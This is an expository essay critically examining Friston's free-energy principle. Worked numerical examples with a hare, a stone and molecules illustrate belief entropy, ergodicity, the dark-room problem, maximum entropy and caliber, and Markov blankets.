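Suppose a hare sits by a hedge that hides a fox half the time. The hare hears a rustle with probability 0.8 if there is a fox and 0.2 if there isn't. It hears a rustle. The joint probabilities are 0.4 for "fox and rustle" and 0.1 for "no fox and rustle", which correspond to energies of 0.916 and 2.303 nats. The total probability of a rustle was 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.693 nats. Three beliefs then score as follows, in nats.

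| Belief (fox, no fox) | Expected energy | Belief entropy | Surprisal | Divergence from posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2), the correct posterior | 1.194 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (1, 0), overconfident | 0.916 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| (0.5, 0.5), underconfident | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

Minimising expected energy alone would make the hare certain there is a fox, while maximising entropy alone would keep it at even odds. The correct belief lies between the two. These two wrong beliefs have the same free energy only because of the numbers chosen. If the likelihoods were 0.6 and 0.4, free energy would be 0.511 nats above the minimum for certainty and only 0.020 above it for even odds, so certainty is the worse mistake when the evidence is weak.

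The first split shows that, among beliefs with equal expected energy, the most uncertain one has the lowest free energy. Suppose a rustle without a fox is equally likely to come from the wind or from a mouse. A hare that assigns probability 0.8 to the fox and 0.2 to the wind has the same expected energy as one that assigns 0.8 to the fox and 0.1 each to the wind and the mouse. But the second hare's belief has 0.139 nats more entropy and therefore a lower free energy. The first hare has no evidence for preferring the wind to the mouse, so its preference reduces entropy without reducing expected energy.

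Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, connect this with the maximum-entropy principle. They also write in a footnote that minimising variational free energy increases the entropy of the belief. That is wrong as a general statement about change over time. A hare that starts from even odds and hears the rustle lowers its belief entropy from 0.693 to 0.500 nats. If its prior for a fox had been 0.2, the same rustle would have taken it to even odds and raised its belief entropy from 0.500 to 0.693 nats. Minimising free energy moves the belief towards the posterior, which may be more or less certain than the agent's earlier belief.

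In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015), a simulated agent's belief entropy falls as it minimises free energy. The agent lives on a ring of 16 cells, with a one-bit sensor that fires more often near a chemical source and a one-bit motor that moves it to the next cell three times in four. At every step it starts from a uniform belief about its position and adjusts that belief in small stages to reduce free energy. The belief stayed too spread out after a few adjustments but came close to the exact posterior after many. Yet when agents were given a target position and run for 500 steps, those with 20 adjustments per step spent their time in much the same places as those with 100. An agent's uncertainty about its position therefore had little effect on how widely it wandered, at least in this very simple world.

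In the second split, the surprisal is the same for every belief in the table. Once the hare has heard the rustle, changing its belief can't make the rustle less surprising, and can at best reduce the divergence to zero. To reduce surprisal, the hare has to act so that its next observations are more probable under its model. Friston's slides illustrate this with a "Bayesian thermostat". An animal that expects to be warm and senses cold can change its prediction, which is perception, or warm itself up, which is action.

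### Does lasting require low entropy?

Friston's argument about the long run starts from the fact that living things stay within narrow limits. According to *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), a mathematical review, the argument runs that organisms must minimise the dispersion of their states because they exist at all. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An animal that persists spends its time in a small part of the range of possible states, so the distribution over its states has low entropy.
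2. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal.
3. If averages over one animal's lifetime equal averages over the distribution, the animal keeps this entropy low by keeping its surprisal low as it goes along.
4. The animal has access only to its sensations, so it keeps the surprisal of those low.
5. It can't compute surprisal either, so it minimises variational free energy, which is never less than surprisal.

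The first step needs more than the fact that a system lasts, because a gas in a sealed box lasts indefinitely at the highest entropy it can have. Friston and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that their mathematics applies equally to steady states of high and low entropy, and that they focus on low-entropy ones to describe biological systems. So we have to add low entropy as a premise about the kind of thing a hare is.

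The assumption in the third step is called ergodicity, and it means that the share of time a single copy of the system spends in each state equals the probability of finding the system there at a random moment. *The Problem of Meaning* gives the example of a fair coin, which lands heads half the time over a long run of flips. Ergodicity would fail for a species of caterpillar in which half the members hatch on oaks and half on birches, and none ever leaves its tree. The entropy of "which tree" would be 0.693 nats across the species but zero over each caterpillar's lifetime, so nobody could work out the species' entropy by following one caterpillar.

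McGregor and colleagues object that most living things resemble the caterpillars more than the coin. They argue that a person is unlikely ever to have exactly the same waking sensory state twice, although a basic sensation such as core body temperature may come close to being ergodic. *Use and Abuse of Entropy in Biology* adds that organisms carry the marks of their history and that a dead one doesn't come back to life. Both points are sound, but the article is less convincing when it also counts driven chemical cycles, such as the build-up and breakdown of glycogen, as a failure of ergodicity. A reaction that cycles from A to B to C and back to A is far from thermal equilibrium, but the share of time one copy spends in each state can still match the share of a large collection that is in that state at any moment.

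Proponents have conceded part of the objection. *Life as we know it* assumes ergodicity but calls this a simplification, because real systems are "only locally ergodic", over the timescale of a life. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) likewise suggests that the assumption may hold close to a system's steady state, but finds it unclear how well the principle holds under small departures from its assumptions. In *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024) describe systems with generative models of how their states or trajectories depend on each other, which they prefer to using random dynamical systems explicitly. The objection therefore applies more to the older argument for the principle than to everything now called the free energy principle.

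The fourth step needs a condition too. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* says that an agent can minimise the entropy of its hidden states indirectly, by minimising that of its sensory states. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* states when this works: the sensations must leave little uncertainty about the hidden states. In symbols, with $X$ for the hidden states and $S$ for the sensations,

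$$H(X) \le H(S) + H(X\mid S)$$

where the last term is the average uncertainty about the states that remains once the sensations are known. If a hare's temperature sense were stuck at 38 °C, its sensory entropy would be zero, and its actual temperature could be anything.

Low entropy isn't a reliable sign of good regulation. McGregor and colleagues quote the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who acknowledged that entropy and average error usually rise and fall together, but said that a mathematician can devise cases in which they are "essentially independent". For example, if an animal's temperature jumped between 30 °C and 42 °C, spending half the time at each, its entropy would be 0.69 nats. An animal whose temperature spent equal time at each of ten values between 37.6 and 38.5 °C would be much healthier, despite a higher entropy of 2.30 nats.

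### A warm hare on a cold night

Under these conditions, an animal can keep the entropy of its visited states low while its belief entropy and the thermodynamic entropy around it both rise. For example, the hare might be in air at 0 °C while someone records its body temperature to the nearest half degree. If 90 per cent of the readings are 38.0 °C and 5 per cent each are 37.5 and 38.5 °C, the entropy of the readings is 0.39 nats. A stone whose temperature drifts evenly between 0 and 20 °C over the year has 41 possible readings, with an entropy of 3.71 nats.

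A hare stays steady by burning food. If it gives off 10 watts of heat, then in an hour it releases 36,000 joules into air at 273 kelvin, which raises the thermodynamic entropy of the surroundings by about 132 joules per kelvin. The thermodynamic entropy of its body stays roughly constant as long as food replaces what it burns.

Meanwhile the wind picks up and drowns out other sounds. A fox could now come or go unheard, so the hare's best belief gradually returns from 0.8 to 0.5.

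| Distribution | Its entropy over the hour |
|---|---|
| Body temperatures that the hare visits | Stays at 0.39 nats |
| The hare's belief about the fox | Rises from 0.50 to 0.69 nats |
| Microstates of the hare's body | Stays roughly constant |
| Microstates of the surroundings | Rises by 132 joules per kelvin |

Friston writes in his slides that biological agents "resist the second law of thermodynamics". The hare resists it only in that its body doesn't cool to the temperature of the air. The total thermodynamic entropy still rises, and faster than it would if the hare were dead and cold. McGregor and colleagues also point out that an organism which exports thermodynamic entropy need not, logically, have low-entropy sensations. For example, the hare loses heat at the same rate whether the night is silent or full of noises.

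Published accounts differ on how closely these entropies are connected. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, which contains the lemma on complexity and the brain's energy use, also describes the entropy in the free-energy principle as "of a fundamentally different sort" from the thermodynamic one. Friston and colleagues (2022) deny that variational free energy is the free energy found in statistical mechanics. Yet *Answering Schrödinger's question* claims that minimising average variational free energy "entails the minimisation of thermodynamic entropy".

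A fever is a counterexample to that claim. Suppose the hare's temperature settles one degree higher, at 39 °C, with the same small variations as before, and 39 °C is now normal in the hare's model. The entropy of the visited temperatures is still 0.39 nats, and the average surprisal of the readings is unchanged. But warming the hare's 3.5-kilogram body by one degree takes about 12,000 joules, so its thermodynamic entropy has risen by about 39 joules per kelvin. The claim could hold only if the visited states were the body's microstates, which neither a thermometer nor the hare's senses record.

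### The dark room

If an animal's goal were to keep the entropy of its sensations low, it could stay in a dark, silent hole, where its sensations would never vary but it would starve. Critics call this the dark-room problem. According to *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has renewed the objection and concluded that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

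*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton presents a dilemma. If the probabilities behind "surprise" are just the frequencies of raw sensations, the agent should block out its senses or move into the dark room. If they come from an interpretation the agent brings with it, they can be anything, and the theory rules out hardly any behaviour.

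Friston accepts that an interpretation, or model, is needed. He says that agents in dark rooms minimise the entropy of sensations as such, $H(s)$, whereas the free-energy principle concerns $H(s\mid m)$, average surprise relative to a model $m$. An animal adapted to a rich environment will find a dark room surprising and leave, while one adapted to caves will stay. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, draw the same distinction and conclude that the dark room was never a real problem. Most agents have prior beliefs that rule out starvation or dehydration, so they would find a long stay in the dark very surprising, however predictable the sensations are.

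This removes the absurd prediction about hares but leaves the other half of Thornton's dilemma. He imagines four surprise-minimising camera robots built to film football matches. Each picks up a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its image. The first calculates probabilities from how light falls on solid objects, judges pink a little unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the edge of the blob. The second uses the statistics of the image itself and does nothing. The third judges untextured colour improbable and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has a model of the world much like a person's, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

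Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model has the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that one must first specify the robots' job and the period over which to take the average. Furthermore, the lowest possible average surprise is zero, and a creature that expects darkness and sits in darkness achieves it. Ranking by average surprise alone would therefore place this creature above any animal that is sometimes surprised. Friston would answer that the creature also has to survive in the dark. That is true, but it makes survival the criterion for selection instead of average surprise.

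He also says in the dialogue that agents minimise their average free energy if they minimise free energy at every moment. This fails whenever a low value now leads to high values later. A hare that stays in a sheltered hollow instead of going out into the snow avoids some surprise tonight but is starving by the end of the week. Later versions of active inference deal with this by scoring whole policies on their expected free energy.

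### Entropy or cross-entropy?

The notation $H(s\mid m)$ suggests an entropy, but a hare in a dark room isn't getting the sensations that its model predicts. Let $r(s)$ be the frequency with which it actually meets each sensation, and hold its model fixed. Its average surprisal is then

$$-\sum_s r(s)\ln p(s\mid m) = H(r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid m)\big)$$

which is a cross-entropy. The names in the literature don't make this easy to see. *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* uses "entropy" for the expected surprise, given a model, about the sensory states an agent encounters. *Brain activity and cognition* gives the name "cross entropy" to the KL divergence inside variational free energy, which is a different quantity again.

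Suppose the hare's model predicts that it will spend 50 per cent of its hours grazing, 30 per cent listening, 16 per cent running and 4 per cent in darkness and silence. Each kind of hour counts as one sensation. Three ways of life compare as follows, in nats.

| How the hare spends its time | Entropy of its sensations | Divergence from the model | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the dark | 0 | 3.219 | 3.219 |
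| As the model predicts | 1.130 | 0 | 1.130 |
| Always grazing | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The first two rows support the reply to the dark-room objection, since the dark room has the lowest entropy but by far the highest average surprisal. However, the hare that only grazes has lower average surprisal than the one that lives exactly as its model predicts. With a fixed model, an agent minimises cross-entropy by seeking out the single most probable sensation every time. So the distinction between $H(s)$ and $H(s\mid m)$ explains why the hare should leave the dark room, but taken alone it implies that the hare should do nothing but graze. A defender could say that the model covers whole sequences, and that a day of nothing but grazing is improbable. That changes which day is best, but the hare should still repeat the most probable day.

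A varied life scores best only if the agent minimises the divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of its sensations, rather than the cross-entropy alone. Schwartenbeck and colleagues do something like this when they score policies by the divergence between likely and desired outcomes. The added entropy term matters for whether such an agent keeps its options open, but the reply to the dark-room objection doesn't include it.

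The fact that the quantity is a cross-entropy helps the minimum-entropy argument in one respect. A cross-entropy is never less than the entropy of the distribution that the events come from, so

$$\text{average free energy} \ge \text{average surprisal} \ge H(r)$$

An agent that keeps its average free energy low therefore keeps the entropy of its sensations low. This doesn't require ergodicity, because $r$ can be the frequencies of sensations over one animal's life, provided its model doesn't change during that time. Low sensory entropy doesn't guarantee low average free energy, as the dark room shows.

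In the 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues equate average free energy with entropy exactly. The equality holds because their generative model is the system's own steady-state distribution, which makes $r$ and $p$ the same, and because they define the belief as the true posterior. But with such a model, a creature whose steady state is to stay in a dark room isn't surprised by being there. The reply to the dark-room objection requires the model to differ from how the animal is now living, so it is incompatible with the exact equality.

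The model must therefore come from somewhere other than the animal's present circumstances. It can't come from how often things happen to members of its species either, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in his blog post *The lure of free energy*. Many insects have thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die very young, yet the young insects don't try to die. Mating can be very rare in the life of a species, yet animals go to great lengths to mate. Schwarz also argues that the dark-room problem comes back unless the agent has a separate source of goals. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* supplies one through prior preferences, and holds that expected free energy then solves the problem elegantly. The hare stays out of the hole because its preferences give starvation a low probability, and predicting what else it will do requires finding out its other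 preferences.

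## Are maximum entropy and minimum free energy the same principle?

Physics textbooks prove that maximising entropy at a fixed average energy gives the same probability distribution as minimising energy minus entropy. Some proponents of the free-energy principle use this result to argue that anyone who accepts Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle has already accepted a form of the free-energy principle. The proof is sound, but whether the larger claim holds depends on whose probabilities each principle concerns and where the constraints come from.

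### Twelve molecules and five units of energy

Suppose twelve molecules can each have an energy of 0, 1 or 2 units, and their total energy is 5 units. There are three possible combinations of how many molecules have each energy.

| Molecules with energy 0, 1 and 2 | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| 8, 3 and 1 | 1,980 |
| 7, 5 and 0 | 792 |
| 9, 1 and 2 | 660 |

If all 3,432 arrangements are equally probable, the first pattern occurs 58 per cent of the time. With many more molecules, nearly all arrangements come very close to a single pattern. Gottwald and Braun use this kind of counting to motivate the maximum-entropy principle, following an argument by Graham Wallis that Jaynes published. As the number of molecules grows, the logarithm of the number of arrangements that produce a pattern, divided by the number of molecules, approaches the Shannon entropy of the shares of molecules in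 each level. So the distribution with the greatest entropy is the one that can come about in the most ways.

To find it in general, one maximises the entropy while holding the average energy at some value $\varepsilon$ and making the probabilities add up to 1. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each condition and looks for the maximum of

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i-\beta\Big(\sum_i p_iE_i-\varepsilon\Big)-\alpha\Big(\sum_i p_i-1\Big)$$

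At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ is zero, so $-\ln p_i-1-\beta E_i-\alpha=0$. Therefore

$$p_i^*=\frac{e^{-\beta E_i}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_i e^{-\beta E_i}$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution. The multiplier $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which equals $1/k_BT$ when the energies are in joules.

The second problem starts from a known $\beta$ and asks for the distribution that minimises

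$$F(p)=\sum_i p_iE_i-\frac{1}{\beta}H(p)$$

The substitution that gave the formula for lost work also works here. It turns $F(p)$ into

$$F(p)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)-\ln Z\Big]$$

For positive $\beta$, this is lowest when $p=p^*$, which is again the Boltzmann distribution. With energies of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$, $Z$ is 1.503. Some possible distributions compare as follows for these values.

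| Probabilities of energies 0, 1 and 2 | Average energy | Entropy (nats) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 (Boltzmann) | 0.425 | 0.832 | −0.408 |
| 0.575, 0.425, 0 | 0.425 | 0.682 | −0.257 |
| 0.788, 0, 0.212 | 0.425 | 0.517 | −0.092 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1.099 | −0.099 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three distributions have the same average energy, and the one with the most entropy has the lowest free energy. The even distribution has still more entropy but too much energy, and the last one has no energy but also no entropy.

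In the first problem, an experimenter measures the average energy and works out $\beta$. In the second, she knows $\beta$ and works out the average energy, which would fall to 0.149 if $\beta$ were 2. The equivalence fails if the average energy is above 1 unit, because the distribution with the greatest entropy then has a negative $\beta$ and maximises $F$ instead of minimising it.

### Is a correct belief a maximum-entropy belief?

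Variational free energy has the same form as $F(p)$, with $-\ln p(s,o)$ as the energy and $\beta=1$. The Boltzmann distribution for this energy is the joint probability divided by its sum over hidden states, which is the exact posterior. So the posterior has the most entropy of any belief with the same expected energy.

*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes the connection a little differently, saying that minimising variational free energy corresponds to maximising entropy "under the constraint that the expected energy is minimised". Taken literally, that constraint is wrong, because it would make the hare that hears a rustle certain there is a fox. To give the correct belief, a probability of 0.8 that there is a fox, the constraint must hold the expected energy at 1.194 nats.

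But the hare isn't given that number, which comes from the posterior it is trying to find. With only two hidden states, the constraint alone would also fix the belief, leaving no entropy to maximise. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) distinguishes the maximum-entropy principle, which treats the energy term as a fixed constraint, from variational inference, which lets energy and entropy vary together. The hare is doing variational inference, and the maximum-entropy principle can describe its answer only after the hare has found it.

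The same calculation agrees with Bayes' rule only at $\beta=1$. It would give the fox a probability of 0.94 at $\beta=2$ and 0.67 at $\beta=1/2$. A physicist can choose the temperature of a gas, but a hare that used any other value of $\beta$ would miscalculate the probability of a fox.

### Two free energies, two fields

Gottwald and Braun argue that theories of agents use two kinds of free energy, which remain distinct even though a substitution turns one formula into the other. "Free energy from constraints" trades off some quantity of interest against uncertainty. Variational free energy measures how far a distribution departs from a reference function, which need not add up to 1, and minimising it is a way to turn that function into a probability distribution. One can always write the reference function as $e^{-\beta E}$, but this doesn't show that $E$ is a quantity anyone has measured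 or wants to constrain.

The difference matters most when an agent has to choose what to do. In the first approach, the agent chooses a distribution over actions that maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $U$ is the utility of an action and $p_0$ describes what the agent would do without thinking. The divergence stands for the cost of deliberation. The best choice gives each action a probability proportional to $p_0(a)e^{\beta U(a)}$, which is a Boltzmann distribution weighted by habit. A small $\beta$ means that thinking is expensive, so the agent mostly follows its habits.

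In active inference, the agent's prior preferences enter the reference function instead. Gottwald and Braun compare several methods on a problem with two actions, one whose outcome is certain and one whose outcome is random. Suppose the hare faces a similar problem, and its preferences assign 0.6 to eating clover and 0.4 to eating grass. The near field always provides clover, while the far field provides clover with probability 0.6 and grass with probability 0.4. The hare has no habit that favours either field.

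If utility is the logarithm of the preference, the near field scores $\ln 0.6=-0.511$ and the far field scores $-0.673$ on average. An agent that trades utility against deliberation therefore chooses the near field 54 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$ and about 83 per cent of the time with $\beta=10$.

An early version of active inference, from 2013, scores an action by how closely its predicted outcomes match the agent's preferences. The predicted outcomes for the far field match them exactly, while those for the near field diverge from them by 0.511 nats. The agent chooses the far field 62.5 per cent of the time.

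Later versions also penalise ambiguity, so the answer depends on why the outcome in the far field is random. If the path leads to one of two patches, and the hare can tell from the food which patch it has reached, there is no ambiguity and the far field keeps its advantage. If the field is instead a single meadow where each meal is clover or grass at random, the food is uncertain even when the hare knows where it is, and the ambiguity is 0.673 nats.

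| Method | Near field | Far field |
|---|---|---|
| Utility with a cost of deliberation, $\beta=1$ | 54% | 46% |
| Early active inference | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Later active inference, two patches | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Later active inference, mixed meadow | 54% | 46% |

The first and last rows agree because two entropy terms cancel. Matching adds the outcome entropy to the average log preference, and the ambiguity penalty subtracts the same amount when all the randomness comes from the observations. In the two-patch case, nothing cancels the outcome entropy, so the active-inference hare seeks varied outcomes.

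The utility agent's free energy also contains an entropy, but it is the entropy of the agent's own choice between fields. It makes the hare less predictable without making either field more attractive. "Entropy" can therefore mean policy entropy in one free-energy formula and outcome entropy in another, and a hare that values outcome entropy may travel further to feed.

Gottwald and Braun also discuss a version of active inference that multiplies the preferences directly into the generative model. This amounts to treating a preference as a probability of success and inferring which action the agent probably took, assuming it succeeded. In this example, it favours the near field, 54 to 46. Whether active inference differs from utility maximisation therefore depends on the version used.

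### A system's beliefs and a modeller's beliefs

In *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics*, Sakthivadivel (2022) makes the stronger claim that the free energy of a system's beliefs is dual to the entropy of the system's own states. By "dual" he means that the two descriptions preserve the same structure but from opposite points of view.

The claim requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Call the internal states $\mu$, the external states $\eta$ and the states of the boundary $b$. The boundary is a Markov blanket if the other two are independent once $b$ is known:

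$$p(\eta\mid\mu,b)=p(\eta\mid b)$$

For a stone lying on the ground, $\mu$ might be the temperature of its core, $b$ the temperature of its surface and $\eta$ the temperature of the air. The surface is a Markov blanket if someone who knows its temperature would learn nothing more about the air temperature by also measuring the core.

In a post about the paper, *Agent/Environment Symmetry and Entropy/Free Energy Duality (Bayesian Mechanics I)* (2022), Sakthivadivel describes the argument in two steps. He first replaces the free energy of beliefs about the surroundings with an entropy of those beliefs under a constraint. He then exchanges internal and external states, and proves that this preserves the features of the free-energy principle. The result is an entropy over the system's own states, under a constraint that specifies which states count as states of that system. For a flame, the constraint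 could require a temperature above the ignition point, a supply of oxygen and certain chemical reactions.

Whose beliefs does each side describe? Suppose the air is warm half the time. The stone is warm 90 per cent of the time when the air is warm, and 30 per cent of the time when the air is cold, because it holds its heat. One can ask two questions about a warm stone in warm air:

1. If the stone is warm, how probable is it that the air is warm? The answer is 0.75, with an entropy of 0.562 nats.
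2. If the air is warm, how probable is it that the stone is warm? The answer is 0.9, with an entropy of 0.325 nats.

The free-energy account treats the first kind of distribution as the system's belief about its surroundings. The maximum-entropy account uses the second kind, which Sakthivadivel describes as outside observers' model of the system. The duality doesn't make the two entropies equal, as the numbers show.

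It does help to explain an apparent contradiction in his paper, where minimising free energy "minimises internal entropy" but also corresponds to maximising the entropy of internal states. The hare's body temperature shows how both can be true. Its readings were 38.0 °C nine times in ten and half a degree higher or lower the rest of the time. Suppose the average must be 38.0 °C and the average squared deviation must be 0.025. The distribution with the greatest entropy under these constraints is almost exactly the hare's, with an entropy of 0.39 nats. Without them, the distribution with the greatest entropy would be spread evenly over every possible reading. The constraints keep the hare's entropy low, but it is almost as high as they allow.

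So a "minimum entropy principle" and a "maximum entropy principle" can describe even the same distribution without conflict, but this reconciliation depends entirely on the constraint.

### The map-and-territory dispute

The stone is an awkward example for the theory, because few people would say that a stone has beliefs about the weather. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024) report in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that some scholars accuse free-energy theorists of mistaking a map for the territory. A scientist may find it useful to describe a stone with equations for inference, but that doesn't mean the stone infers anything, just as a planet doesn't solve the equations astronomers use to predict its orbit. In a later paper, Ramstead and colleagues trace the general worry about models in physics to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

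Ramstead and colleagues first reply that the theory contains two distinct models, one inside the other. In the scientist's model of the stone, the stone's internal states carry information about the air, so the scientist can treat the stone as a statistical estimator of the air's temperature. The scientist's model is thus a map of a part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. They suggest the word "estimator" for readers who dislike "belief".

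Their second reply uses the duality. Maximum entropy gives a scientist the best model possible under known constraints. If the system also models its surroundings as well as its own constraints allow, it too will use maximum entropy. A scientist who applies the free-energy principle will then reproduce the system's own model. They call this "Jaynes optimality" and conclude that the free-energy principle is uniquely the ideal model of generic systems in statistical physics.

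The first reply is to the charge that the theory must confuse the two models. A warm stone carries information about the air whether or not anyone is looking, but it doesn't contain the number 0.75. Calculating that number requires knowing how often the air is warm and how often stones stay warm in cold air, and only an observer has counted these. The entropy of 0.562 nats is the uncertainty of someone who has read the stone's temperature and knows those frequencies. It isn't the stone's thermodynamic entropy, and the stone doesn't use it.

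The second reply is weaker because it assumes that systems model their surroundings optimally, which is what critics doubt. Maximum entropy is a good rule for scientists, but that doesn't show that hares, let alone stones, follow it.

In the later paper, from June 2024, Ramstead and colleagues make a more modest case. They call inference "a useful explanatory fiction", which the object may or may not entertain, and grant that people can still mistake a free-energy model for reality. They no longer disagree with their critics about the stone. But whether anything in the hare's brain represents probabilities and uses them is still a factual question, which neither the duality nor the charge of fallacy can settle.

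### A constraint for every distribution

Any distribution whatsoever maximises entropy under some constraint. Take a distribution $p$ and require that the average of $-\ln p(x)$ equal $H(p)$. For every distribution $q$ that meets this requirement,

$$H(q)\le-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x)=H(p)$$

because a cross-entropy is never less than the corresponding entropy. So $p$ has the greatest entropy of them all.

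That a system maximises entropy under constraints is as true of the very sick animal whose temperature jumps between 30 °C and 42 °C as it is of the healthy hare. If the constraint is that the sick animal's temperature must be one of those two values, then spending half its time at each gives the distribution with the greatest possible entropy.

Markov blankets do little to narrow the theory down. Sakthivadivel argues one can construct a blanket for any stationary system within an environment by counting enough hidden variables as part of the boundary. He calls this step a "sleight of hand" that lets him discuss a simplified version of the principle, and says the interesting version applies only to much more particular systems. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* is stricter, applying the principle straightforwardly only to systems whose internal states, and also the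 active states through which they affect their surroundings, outnumber their sensory states. A stone with one internal temperature and one surface temperature would not qualify.

Sakthivadivel acknowledges that he presupposes what a system ought to be and then describes how it stays that way. He claims the duality is useful because researchers have proved much more about entropy than about variational free energy, and it lets them apply those results to free energy. That is a good reason for a mathematician to want the duality, but whoever is studying the animal must still choose the constraint.

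A constraint can be tested against the world if the modeller fixes it in advance and it is simpler than the data. For the hare, the average and the squared deviation together predict a reading of 39.0 °C less than once in 100,000 measurements. A day of fever would refute that prediction and show that the constraint was wrong or incomplete. By contrast, a constraint derived afterwards from the full distribution would fit any readings, including those from the fever and the recovery.

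This also limits the claim in Sakthivadivel's post that anyone who accepts maximum entropy automatically accepts some simple form of the free-energy principle. *The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences* (2025) describes maximum entropy as the least biased way to make consistent inferences under a constraint. Someone can adopt it as a rule for her own reasoning about hares without having a view on how hares reason. She would be committed to the modeller's half of the duality but would need further evidence for the other half.

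The duality alone also implies nothing about heat. Sakthivadivel states that his free energy isn't truly thermodynamic, and the constraints on the hare concern its thermometer readings, not its microstates.

### Entropy over paths

A distribution over states also leaves out the order in which a system visits them. Jaynes's rule extends to whole histories under the name of maximum caliber: among the distributions over paths that fit the known facts, adopt the one with the greatest entropy. With $\gamma$ for a path, the quantity to maximise is

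$$-\sum_\gamma p(\gamma)\ln p(\gamma)$$

Two hypothetical molecules can each take three shapes, A, B and C, arranged in a ring. At every step, the first molecule moves clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. The second is driven by an energy source and moves clockwise nine times in ten. An observer who knows only that the second molecule averages 0.8 net clockwise moves per step, and who applies maximum caliber, will treat each step as independent, with a 0.9 probability of moving clockwise.

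Both molecules spend a third of their time in each shape, so they have the same distribution over states. But their paths differ in path entropy and in the thermodynamic entropy that each molecule produces. Standard theory equates the thermodynamic entropy produced with $k_B$ times the KL divergence between the distribution of paths and the distribution of the same paths run backwards, provided the steps capture all the physical changes involved.

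| | Undriven molecule | Driven molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over shapes (nats) | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Path entropy per step (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Thermodynamic entropy produced per step (J/K) | 0 | $2.4\times10^{-23}$ |

The molecule with more path entropy produces less thermodynamic entropy. Path entropy measures how hard it is to predict a molecule's next move, and the driven molecule is easier to predict because something is pushing it round.

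Sakthivadivel's 2022 proof concerns states, and he acknowledges that this restricts it to systems that are effectively in equilibrium. In his post he describes it as "most informative about boring things", such as stones. He says maximum caliber is better suited to systems whose behaviour depends on their history, but leaves it for later work. Ramstead and colleagues take up that work in their June 2024 paper, which formulates the free-energy principle for trajectories as well as states, for any system with a Markov blanket and a characteristic set of states.

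*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which connects the free-energy principle with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, distinguishes two grounds for linking the principle to maximum entropy and maximum caliber. The first is that constrained entropy maximisation and free-energy minimisation are computationally equivalent. The second is a derivation of the mechanics of belief from thermodynamic maximum-entropy methods, intended to base "belief" and "inference" on physical dynamics. The equivalence requires no physics, but the derivation can support a conclusion about heat only if its paths are paths of physical microstates.

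Maximum caliber also differs from the maximum occupancy principle, though both concern the entropy of paths. In maximum caliber, an observer chooses the most noncommittal distribution over what a system might do, and the system itself may have some other goal. The maximum occupancy principle describes an agent that chooses its actions to make its own paths varied.

A hare that moved among three fields in the same pattern as the driven molecule would have a path entropy of 0.325 nats per move. The formula for entropy production would give only a lower limit on the hare's entropy production, $2.4\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin per move, because a record of which field the hare is in leaves out nearly everything its body does.

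## Does minimising free energy keep an agent's options open?

An agent keeps its options open by acting so that it can still bring about many different outcomes later. Schwartenbeck and colleagues argue that an agent which minimises surprise will value such opportunities, because its score for each policy includes the entropy of that policy's future outcomes. Their algebra is correct, but the entropy appears only when a KL divergence replaces surprise. Outcome entropy can also be just as high when chance determines what happens as when the agent does.

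### Where the entropy term comes from

Let $q(o\mid\pi)$ be the outcomes that an agent predicts under a policy $\pi$, and let $p(o)$ be its prior preferences. Schwartenbeck and colleagues define the value of the policy as minus the KL divergence of the first from the second. If we write out the logarithm, the value splits in two:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o)\big)=H\big[q(o\mid\pi)\big]+\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\ln p(o)$$

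The first term is outcome entropy. The second is expected utility, if an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its preference probability. When one outcome is much better than the rest, the best policy is the one that makes it most likely. When the outcomes are about equally good, all policies have almost the same expected utility, and the best one makes every outcome equally probable. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people care more about variety when they buy a chocolate bar than when they buy a car. An agent that only maximised expected utility would need an extra term to behave like this.

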